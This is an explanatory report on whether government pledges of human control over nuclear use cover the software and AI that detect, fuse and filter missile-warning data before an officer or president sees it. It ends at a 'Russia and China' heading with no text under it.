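# Human judgment in nuclear decisions when AI prepares the warning

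## How a missile warning reaches the person who decides

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications links through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) repeats an estimate that the American version is made up of some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The early-warning part of NC3 uses satellites and radar to detect a missile launch or attack soon enough to act before impact. Computers have done much of that work for half a century, and the Pentagon is now looking for AI to pick out missile threats, according to Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026).

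Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, which means that no weapon is launched without a person's consent. But that person cannot see a missile rise on the far side of the world. If they know only what machines report, they cannot tell a real attack from a faulty report, and their power to veto a launch is worth little.

The usual terms for human control describe control over the action but don't cover the warning report. A human is "in the loop" when the action cannot happen unless a person authorises it, "on the loop" when the system acts by itself but a person can stop it, and "out of the loop" when no person can do either. The US military adopted a definition of this kind for weapons in 2012, but the nuclear states have not agreed on a shared one, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear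 Weapons Use at a Glance*.

An oversight requirement is a rule that states what a human must be able to know, do and refuse, in terms that someone else can check. Such a rule therefore has to settle several points, from which acts it covers to how an inspector would find out whether people follow it. The following sections discuss each point.

### One warning, step by step

The American warning chain is the best documented. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook, divides the chain into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Suppose someone has just fired a ballistic missile at the United States from a silo in Asia.

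Surveillance begins in orbit, where the infrared satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the intense heat of a missile's motor in the first minutes of flight, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. An older generation of satellites, first launched in 1970, served alongside them until September 2026, when the US Space Force retired the last two, according to Albon (2026) in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. No human judgment is involved at this stage. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) wrote in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the system of their day compared each new heat signature with signatures it had recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. The older satellites also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, which can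 look similar from space.

The readings go down to a ground station at Buckley, in Colorado, for data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one description of what is happening. The best public guide to this stage is an instruction that US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and later released with parts blacked out. Hayes (2026) examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and warns that newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction describes three tasks. Detection picks out a launch from background noise such as aurora and solar glare. Discrimination uses features such as location and direction to separate launches that threaten US interests from those that do not. Notification sends the result to the command centres. Software and a human crew share these tasks, and the instruction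 does not clearly define who makes the final decision, since a notification may come from the sensor system, the operator, or both. The crew gets plenty of practice, because even an uneventful shift at Buckley normally involves between six and 20 missiles, according to Hayes.

Some minutes later the missile climbs into the view of a ground radar. The United States has early-warning radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, among other places. A radar tracks the missile as a solid object and does not depend on its heat, so it can confirm or contradict the satellite. American practice is to seek both kinds of evidence before treating an attack as real. The radar's computer also predicts where the missile will land. In the 1980s the operator of one type of radar also sent his or her own confidence in the report along with the data, according to *Defensive Watch* (1985),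 an Air Force officer's account of the system in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Satellite and radar reports go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns both governments of an attack on North America. People are most involved at this stage. Warning officers look at automated displays of the event, then speak to the sensor sites to check whether the information is valid. Intelligence reports may or may not support it. The NORAD commander then assesses how likely it is that an attack is under way. According to the Department of Defense, this assessment combines the sensor information with the commander's judgment of its validity.

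As concern grows, more senior people join the call. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference and gave figures for January 1979 to June 1980. The lowest level, the missile display conference, brought together the duty officers of four command posts. They held 3,703 routine conferences for harmless events and sensor adjustments, and another 147 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. The second level, the threat assessment conference, met four times. It brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could order steps to protect the forces, such as readying aircraft for take-off. The third level, the missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

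So the president took part in none of these several thousand judgments. Officers far below made nearly all of them, and if one had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the president would not have been warned. Hayes notes that no comparable recent figures are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the proportions are still the same.

If these checks do not rule out the threat, the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs join an emergency conference and hear the assessment of whether North America, US forces or allies are under attack. Advisers explain the possible responses, but only the president can authorise nuclear use. By then the evidence has passed through a satellite, a ground station, a radar, a warning centre and a commander's judgment. These steps are "upstream" of the decision, meaning they lie between the sensor or source and the moment a person is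 asked to decide.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces estimates that a land-based missile from the other side of the world would arrive in around 30 minutes, and a submarine's missile in perhaps half that. A president who wanted to retaliate before the attack damaged American weapons or the command system would have to fit everything from identifying the attack to launching the reply into the flight time. Launching nuclear forces on evidence of an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed, is known as launch on warning. A first explosion would give some proof of an attack, and the United States keeps a separate set of sensors in orbit to detect nuclear detonations, but a president who launches on warning has to decide before that proof is available.

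### What software has taken over since the Cold War

Much of the chain was already automatic forty years ago. According to the Air & Space Forces Magazine account of 1985, sensors sent launch data to NORAD's headquarters without human help, and radars computed the points of impact. People compared the data and questioned it. NORAD's command director called the sensor sites and then told the other command posts whether the launch was a threat. Senators Hart and Goldwater explained that, as a further safeguard, the satellites and the main submarine-missile radars fed their data directly to all four command posts, so officers at the other three could compare NORAD's processed version with one that had not passed through NORAD's computers. They granted that the country depended on computers for warning but insisted that "we are not controlled by them", arguing that trained people evaluated the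 data at every step.

That was a reasonable account of what human control secures, and it depended on those people having something to evaluate. Software has since moved further up the chain, towards the assessment. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe algorithms that combine the raw feeds and characterise the potential threat, and systems that classify and escalate alerts by themselves once the data cross a preset threshold. Other tools calculate each missile's track and check it against intelligence databases to estimate whether the alert is genuine, which is close to what the command director used to do by telephone. Near the end of the chain, software in the command centres presents leaders with options and their consequences. All of these are decision-support systems, which inform or advise a person who keeps formal authority.

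People still verify the output. But Saltini and colleagues add that, because there are so few minutes available, preconfigured software does much of the calculation and flags the most urgent information. Deciding what is urgent is a judgment, so an officer who sees only the flagged items has handed part of the assessment to the software, even though the officer's formal authority hasn't changed.

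How far automation has gone is hard to establish because much of the warning system is secret. Saltini and colleagues worked from open literature and inferred some of what they describe. The official handbook still includes the voice calls to sensor sites. The safest description is probably the one in Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), which calls today's early warning semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting what comes in.

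### The other nuclear states

Outsiders know far less about the warning systems of other nuclear states. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia, like the United States, runs a vast Cold War system that links hundreds of installations to a single decision-maker, while China has a simpler, newer one with less old hardware to work around. In India and Pakistan, a collective authority led by the prime minister oversees nuclear weapons, and the command hubs are close to the political capitals. Britain shares in American warning through the radar at Fylingdales, in Yorkshire. The Nautilus Institute, a research group that has compared these systems, found North Korea's hard to assess at all. These accounts cover how the systems are organised, but not which officer in Moscow or Beijing can call a warning false, or what that officer sees on the screen. Hayes, who directs the institute, published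 the American instruction in the hope that other nuclear states would begin to release theirs.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed attack). These errors are connected because at some point in the chain a continuous measurement has to become a yes or a no.

Suppose that software gives every heat source a score for how closely it resembles a missile and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold, *t*. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sources that score above *t*. The miss rate is the share of real launches that score at *t* or below. Some fires look rather like missiles and some launches show up faintly, so the two sets of scores overlap. With invented figures of 1,000 harmless sources and 20 real launches, the result might be this:

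| Threshold *t* | False alarms (of 1,000) | Missed launches (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 0 |
| 60 | 50 | 1 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 |

Raising the threshold removes false alerts but eventually removes real ones too. Lowering it adds alerts of both kinds. To reduce both false alarms and missed launches, engineers have to make the scores for real launches overlap less with those for false alarms. They can do this with a sharper sensor, a second kind of sensor, or software that discriminates better. Better software is the main attraction of AI for missile warning, though someone still has to choose its threshold.

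The American instruction describes the relation between a system's ability to do its job and its rate of anomalous reports as "adjustable", and adds that the potential for anomalous reports can never be eliminated. For example, when short-range missiles are aimed at troops in a theatre of war, commanders want the fastest possible report so that people can take cover, and they accept more false reports in exchange. For an attack on the United States, the instruction requires warning that is "unambiguous". Hayes reads the difference as a deliberate and sensible policy choice, since taking shelter needlessly does little harm, while a needless nuclear launch could be catastrophic. Hayes is much less impressed by the word "unambiguous", which the instruction repeats throughout, because information in a crisis is usually degraded. The two kinds of warning are also not completely separate, since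 they rely on the same satellites and the same ground station.

The right threshold for a warning depends on how the state plans to respond. A government prepared to absorb a first strike and retaliate with its surviving weapons, such as those on submarines, can tolerate a late or missed warning and set its threshold high. A government that plans to launch on warning has reason to keep its sensors sensitive, because an attack it misses may destroy the weapons it meant to fire. However, false alarms are also most dangerous under this policy.

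Human checks can be loosened in the same way as a threshold. In peacetime, the instruction requires an operator in the theatre warning system to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may require only one.

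## What governments have promised, and which acts the words cover

A warning operator who presses a release button takes part in the process, and a government could cite that as human control. Whether pressing the button fulfills the government's promise depends on which acts the promise covers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some statement on record. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found no clear official position for the other two, Israel and North Korea.

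### The pledges side by side

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the most detailed promise in July 2022, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They undertook to maintain "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ...". "Employment" is the military word for use. The three governments described this as long-standing policy and offered it for the conference to endorse.

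The Biden administration repeated most of the phrase that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy. The administration promised a human "in the loop" instead of human control and involvement, and it specified decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so the promise also covers a decision to stop. At a meeting in November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a much narrower commitment, which covers human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information on which that decision is based.

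In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense law, the U.S. Congress declared that AI must not undermine the principle that a president's decisions on nuclear use require "positive human actions in execution". A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, rather than merely not objecting. These actions come after the president has decided. The section mentions early-warning networks only as something AI could make more secure.

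The table compares these texts with later ones, mostly as the Arms Control Association quotes them. The Russian wording is a machine translation.

| Statement | What people keep | Over which acts | Preparing the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, July 2022 | "control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision | Covered, if "critical" |
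| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human "in the loop" | the same, for starting and ending nuclear use | Covered, if "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | control | the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| Section 1638, defense act for 2025 | "positive human actions" | "execution" of the president's decisions | Not covered |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility" and control | "all relevant weapons systems" | Probably not covered |
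| Indian foreign secretary, February 2026 | control | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | a human "in the loop", "in all cases" | "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Covered, but to what extent is unclear |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "involvement and judgment" in a "decisive role" | "the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
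| Pakistani submission to the UN | "meaningful human control" | "employment decisions" | Not mentioned |

The American report of 2026 closely resembles the 2022 pledge, but the word "all" has moved. The 2022 promise covered all critical actions, which suggests a human for each of them. In 2026 it applies "in all cases" and no longer mentions actions, so an official could argue that one human per case is enough. But the Trump administration also dropped "critical", a word that lets a government exempt any step it considers minor. Both changes may have been unintentional.

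The Chinese government said the purpose of human control was to prevent "unauthorized actions". That purpose doesn't cover a launch that a leader orders because of a false warning, since such a launch is authorised. In a separate strategy of June 2022, the British government promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. This is a firm commitment about who is in charge, but it doesn't limit what software may do beneath them.

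Russia's phrase "the field of nuclear weapons" is broad and could include radars, but human judgment could play a "decisive role" at the last step even if software had done everything before it. India's foreign secretary spoke of decisions in the plural, which may include a decision to put forces on alert. Pakistan supported meaningful human control as a principle and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that term covers only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so it isn't clear that Pakistan was promising anything itself. However, Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, and that document repeats the 2022 phrase, including the word "informing".

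### What "informing" adds

An action informs a decision if it supplies or shapes what the decision-maker knows. Examples include a ground station classifying a heat source as a missile, an intelligence analyst judging that an adversary is preparing to strike, and an officer giving a summary on the conference call. On a strict reading, the 2022 paper promises human control over every one of these steps that is critical. It can also be read loosely, as promising only that a person will handle the information somewhere between the sensor and the president.

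Both readings have problems. The three governments called their promise long-standing policy, but by 2022 computers had been sorting satellite and radar data for decades without a person judging each measurement. Under the strict reading, the governments were already breaking their promise when they made it. But if one person anywhere in the chain were enough, they didn't need to write "all actions" and could have covered only the decision itself, as Biden and Xi later did. They also promised both control and involvement, and someone who relays a message is involved without controlling its content.

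A more workable interpretation would let software do the sorting as long as a person can examine and reject the result. The 2022 paper allows this reading but doesn't require it. Su and colleagues found that no state, nuclear-armed or not, had fully set out which actions the phrase covers.

What the promise covers also depends heavily on the word "critical", which the three governments left undefined. One sensible test is whether a mistake at that step could, by itself, change what the leader believes about an attack. Classifying a heat source would easily pass this test. But a government could instead count as critical only the steps where it already has people, and then the promise would require no change.

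Some governments have described their decision process in enough detail to show which steps inform a decision. In India, only the political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council supplies it with inputs. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 refers to the receipt of data on ballistic missile launches and to judgments about how serious a conventional threat is. According to Su and colleagues, US military commands nominate, vet and select targets long before any crisis, and senior officials advise the president during one. For these states at least, a drafter could use such descriptions to start a list of the acts that inform a decision.

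### One alert under the different wordings

Suppose that a fuel depot catches fire near a known missile base and a satellite picks up the bright heat source. Software compares it with stored signatures, discards a few readings that don't fit, and labels the event a ballistic missile with high confidence. An officer sees the label and a map, but not the discarded readings. With a minute to check the alert, the officer notices nothing wrong and forwards it. A commander hears that confidence is high and brings in the president.

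The United States keeps to the November 2024 wording because the president makes the decision. If crews then have to carry out the order by hand, it also respects the principle in Section 1638. It could still launch a nuclear strike in response to a fire mistaken for an attack.

On the loose reading of the 2022 paper, the officer's click is also enough, because a person stood between the software and the commander and could have withheld the alert. On the strict reading, the United States broke its promise before the officer was involved. The software labelled the fire a missile and discarded the contrary evidence. Nobody controlled either act, and both were critical to what the president heard. The officer's approval doesn't change this, because the officer never saw the discarded evidence.

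The two readings therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same minute of work. An inspector couldn't judge whether the officer exercised control from a log that recorded only that the system raised an alert and that an officer reviewed and released it. The inspector would also need to know what was on the screen, what the officer could have called up, and whether the officer had the authority to refuse.

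Suppose instead that the heat source is a real missile and the software dismisses it as a fire. No alert appears, so the loose reading hardly applies, because no officer has a message to handle. A promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" doesn't help much either if the software determines what counts as a case. The strict reading does cover the dismissal, since hiding a real launch affects what the leader knows as much as reporting a false one does. But the strict reading is demanding, because nobody can check every satellite signal that is discarded. Human control over dismissals would have to mean something else, such as setting the threshold and reviewing a sample of what falls below it.

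### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Diplomats have faced a version of this problem in their long-running talks on autonomous weapons. Su and colleagues report that the talks' emphasis on accountability, judgment and the ability to intervene has shaped the nuclear debate, but that states interpret these ideas very differently. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known attempt to distinguish real control from a formality. A person who presses a button without understanding what it does has control in some sense, and the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude that case.

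Russia opposes using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it objected that international law does not clearly define this term or several related ones, including "traceability" and "explainability". Russia accepted the principle of human control and listed several ways of exercising it. The objection is fair, because a government can claim to meet an undefined standard whatever it does. But the "decisive role" in Russia's own 2026 report is also undefined. Leaving out "traceability" would also remove the term that comes closest to describing what the officer in the example lacked, a way to trace the label back to the readings.

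The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that this doesn't require manual control. A person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon, which could then operate by itself. Human judgment can therefore come early and only once. If officials applied this standard to missile warning, a general who approved the classification software in peacetime might count as having exercised judgment over every alert it later produced.

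Even the scope of that directive is disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but favours updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted non-binding resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which covers nuclear command, control and communications. Its main demand, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), is that states maintain "human control and oversight" over these systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, this was the Assembly's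 first attempt to deal with the subject.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that China, India and Pakistan abstained. So no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, though seven had promised human control themselves or were about to.

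The Assembly's demand covers systems as well as decisions, so it is broader than most of the pledges. How much broader depends on what counts as NC3. Su and colleagues explain that the American definition covers situational awareness, which would include early warning, while in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control. Two governments could therefore accept the same sentence and disagree about whether it applies to a missile-warning satellite.

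France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution even though they had promised something similar in 2022, so it would be wrong to read the votes against as a rejection of human control. The American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it saw a step towards "a global governance regime". This suggests that the United States is willing to describe its own practice but not to let others set rules for it. The other eight opponents may have had different reasons.

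The nuclear powers again did not define their terms in their national reports for the 2026 NPT review conference. France, for example, referred to its 2022 commitment. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce the principle.

### American rules, in force and in draft

An American programme manager doesn't have to comply with an international pledge until an order or a law applies it to the Pentagon. The main order on AI in national security used to be National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024 together with a framework for government agencies. On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The new document doesn't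 name the framework, but that phrase almost certainly includes it, so a drafter should not rely on the framework as current policy.

The published text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires AI in national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This describes a human on the loop, who may learn of a mistake after the system has acted on it. That is tolerable for many uses of AI, but not for a warning that leaves a president a few minutes to decide. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive issues, which may contain stricter rules.

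In the same memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's approval process for an urgent military need, although the defense act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. For missile warning, the more important limit is that the directive is about weapons. Software that classifies a heat source does not select targets or fire anything, so even a much stricter version of the directive might not apply to it.

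Two Senate bills of 2026 would turn part of the nuclear pledge into law. One of them, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by Senators Coons and Reed, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". This ban roughly matches what Biden and Xi agreed, and it doesn't cover the information behind the decision. The bill would also require the Pentagon to review AI whose failure would severely affect a mission, which seems to include missile-warning software. But it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which arguably include missile-warning software too, so the Pentagon could argue that the review doesn't apply.

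The other bill, S. 4113, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, according to a summary of *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* on the legislation tracker Congress Docket. The defense secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban. Read literally, the ban covers only the last step, so software could still prepare the warning, assess it and recommend a response.

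Congress may also act through the defense act for 2027. The House and Senate drafts both included provisions on autonomous weapons when Basumallik and colleagues compared them in July 2026, though the final text could still differ substantially. The House draft would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. The Senate draft is more detailed and keeps the standard of appropriate human judgment. Identifying a responsible person would improve on "a human", who could be anyone. But the House provision is tied to the use of force. In the example of the burning depot, it would identify the people who ordered and carried out the strike, but not necessarily whoever approved the software that misidentified the fire as a missile.

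An oversight requirement would have to list each act it covers, starting with the software's first classification of a reading and including any decision to dismiss a reading. For each act, it would have to state whether a person must perform it, approve it before it takes effect, or be able to overrule it.

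## How software combines warning data, and what the human no longer sees

A drafter listing the acts that shape a warning has to know where software settles a question before any person looks at it. Software does this at several points, the last of which is the alert, and some information is lost at each.

### From a hot spot to an alert

In the example of the missile from the silo in Asia, a satellite detects it first, and a radar in Alaska detects it some minutes later. The American software is secret, but most programs that track moving objects with several sensors go through similar steps. The numbers below are invented.

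The satellite repeatedly measures infrared brightness at every point in its view. For each point, the software stores a usual brightness, say 100 units, and a normal variation, say 4. It keeps only points that exceed their usual brightness by more than five times the variation, here anything above 120. The rocket motor reaches 180, so the software keeps it. A rocket under thick cloud might reach only 115, and the software would drop it along with almost everything else the satellite measures.

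The software then has to work out which detections belong to the same object, a step that engineers call association. This is fairly easy while the motor burns, because the bright points form a line. After the motor stops, the satellite loses the missile, and the software can only project its path forward until the radar reports something. To judge whether the radar has found the same object, the software compares the gap between the two positions with the likely errors in both:

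*d* = gap ÷ √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

Here *σ*₁ is the typical error of the projection, 30 km, and *σ*₂ is that of the radar, 10 km, so the square root is about 32 km. An object 60 km from the projected position has a *d* of 1.9, and one 200 km away has a *d* of 6.3. If the engineers set the limit at 3, the software joins the nearer object to the satellite's track and treats the other as a different object. Real programs also compare speed and direction.

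From then on, the system reports one missile seen by two sensors. If the nearer object was really space debris, the radar never saw the missile, but the report looks the same. Such an error can undermine the two-sensor rule, the American practice of seeking confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor. According to Saltini and colleagues, the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Software matches the detections, which confirm each other only if they are of the same object.

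The next step, tracking, merges the two positions into one estimate:

new position = projected position + *K* × (radar position − projected position)

The factor *K* is *σ*₁² ÷ (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²), or 0.9, so the software moves its estimate 54 of the 60 km towards the radar's figure. The output no longer shows that the sensors disagreed. The software also leaves out measurements that fall too far from the projected path. These are usually noise, but a run of them may mean that the missile is manoeuvring and that the projection, which assumes free fall, is wrong. This could happen with newer weapons. In *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026), NORAD's commander told the Senate that Russia has fielded intercontinental missiles with hypersonic glide vehicles, which can change course in flight, and that China has begun to field a conventionally armed one.

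The software classifies an object by comparing records of earlier launches with the object's speed, its altitude and the way its heat rose and faded. A ballistic missile might be the best match, and a rocket carrying a satellite might fit almost as well, but the officer sees only "ballistic missile".

The software also attaches a confidence score. A score of 0.9 should mean that nine in ten events with that score are real, but this holds only if engineers have checked old scores against outcomes and the new event resembles the old ones. A single number also does not show the reason for any doubt. An event might score 0.7 because the signal is faint, in which case an officer could wait for a better reading, or because the satellite and the radar disagree, in which case the officer should call both sites. Finally, the software compares the score with the alert threshold and does not show the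 officer any event that falls below it.

### Written rules and learned models

At any of these steps, engineers can write the rule themselves or have a program derive one from examples. Written rules in warning systems go back to radars designed in the 1950s, which filtered cluttered echoes automatically, according to the Federation of American Scientists paper *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026). With such rules, if the system dropped a reading, an engineer could find the rule responsible and change it.

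A learned model is harder to question. Engineers collect past events, label each one real or false, and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The simplest kind multiplies each feature *x* of an event, such as speed or altitude, by a weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

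*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*)

The engineers choose the features, and training sets the weights. With three features, a person can read the weights and see what drove the score. Larger models pass the features through many layers with thousands or millions of weights, and no single weight has a meaning that an officer could dispute. But such a model can use combinations of features that no engineer would have thought to specify.

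A learned model also depends on the examples used to train it. According to Guillot, Russia's president has announced that the new Sarmat missile will be able to approach North America from the south, in the hope of evading older warning radars. A written rule built for attacks over the Arctic would work badly against such a missile, but a reviewer could find the assumption in the code. A model trained only on northern trajectories might give the missile a low score for no visible reason.

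### A synthesis engine for missile threats

The clearest public description of what the Pentagon wants next is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. The call closed on 24 September 2026. The unit wants AI software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should also attribute events to particular actors, which in a nuclear crisis would mean identifying the country to retaliate against.

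Results must reach the display within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. A person can't examine the data in that time, so the software would complete every step from detection to confidence score before an operator saw the event. The output would go to operators as pictures and directly to other machines to drive automated command and control. The alerts have to support a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or full automation, so whether a person has to approve anything would depend on how each user sets up the product.

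The Defense Innovation Unit asked for safeguards that require outputs to come with transparent reasoning, confidence scores and provenance, a record of which sensor or source each part of a conclusion came from and how it was processed. These are good requirements, and many existing systems probably couldn't meet them. But the safeguards mostly explain the software's conclusion and reveal much less about what it left out.

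| What the software settles | What a person would need to question it | What the call requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which readings to keep | A sample of readings just below the threshold | Years of stored data, but rejected readings not specified |
| Which detections belong together | The sensors joined, and the pairings rejected | Provenance, which should identify the sensors joined |
| Which measurements fit the track | The measurements ignored | Not specified |
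| What the object is | The reasons, and the next most likely label | Transparent reasoning |
| How confident to be | How past scores compared with outcomes | A score, and documents for the government to evaluate the models |
| Whether to alert anyone | The threshold, and events just below it | Not specified |

These safeguards are in tension with the unit's hope, stated in the same call, that the software will find hidden patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". An operator could see which sources contributed to such a pattern but might still have no way to judge whether it was real. The unit also favours bidders who can retrain and redeploy their models automatically, so what an operator has learned about how the software behaves could go out of date without the operator noticing.

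Peck reported the call as a missile-defence project, and it does not say that the software will feed nuclear decisions. The demand for speed makes sense in missile defence, because operators have to allocate scarce interceptors quickly, and firing one at a false target is expensive but rarely catastrophic. However, if the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award a production contract without further competition, and other parts of the department could use the software. Software designed for interceptors could then reach a warning centre without anyone deciding to put AI into nuclear command and control.

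### What the American commands are building

A learned model for missile warning was already in development before this call. In 2022, a team at Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, won an internal competition with a proposal to filter out false missile tracks. According to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The model uses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, it reduced false tracks by 80 percent without discarding a real event.

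If 6,500 events a month included 1,200 false ones for each real one, only five or six would be real, yet Hayes reports six to 20 missiles in a single uneventful shift at Buckley. The two numbers probably count tracks at different stages of processing. If the trial had the same ratio of false to real events, it contained only about 80 real ones, too few to show that the filter almost never loses one.

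An 80 percent cut would leave 240 of the 1,200 false tracks per real event. Operators would never see the other 960, or any real missile that the filter mistook for a false track. Anita McCorvey, who led the team, wanted to reduce what operators must read and evaluate until "all they have to do is make the final decision". That is a sensible aim for a tired crew, but it leaves them with less information for making the decision.

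*New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, by Reim, reports that the filter was due in the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System in 2025, but public sources don't confirm that it entered service. Space Operations Command announced that the crew at Buckley accepted new data-processing software for missile warning in September 2025. The software is part of a ground system called FORGE. *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, by Sodders, explains that FORGE has to take in data from old and new satellites and from ground sensors, then fuse and distribute them quickly. The amount of data to be fused will probably grow, because the Space Force is preparing to field a new set of warning satellites, according to Albon.

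At NORAD, plans for AI are more general. The Air Force has requested $39.2 million for 2027 to prepare data centres for AI at NORAD and its sister headquarters, US Northern Command. According to the budget request, quoted in Forecast International's *NORAD’s Two Paths Amid Modernization* (2026), analysts would get "AI driven dashboards" and alerts that combine sensor feeds with logistics and mission plans. The examples given are border monitoring, trafficking and general awareness of what is moving near North America. They don't include missile warning, although the same headquarters assesses missile attacks.

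US Strategic Command has been more explicit. In a March 2025 statement to the Senate, its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and saw opportunities to move towards adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture. Saltini and colleagues note that this was the first such annual statement with a section on AI in nuclear command and control. Cotton also repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision. That promise seems hard to reconcile with a filter that deletes tracks before anyone sees them. Cotton's successor, Correll, wants to fuse space-based sensors with intelligence sources but said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

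Experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command and control. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into these systems. Shanahan is a retired general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone video and other intelligence with AI. Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, thought it highly likely that integration was already under way, but they inferred this partly from AI companies' work with the nuclear weapons laboratories, which is not missile warning. According to Hays, Strategic Command is exploring the technology, but the United States has made no explicit decision to put it at the critical decision points. The false-track filter counts against Shanahan's claim, since the satellites it serves are the first link in nuclear warning.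 Part of the disagreement is probably about whether a filter at a ground station counts as part of nuclear command and control.

### Russia and China

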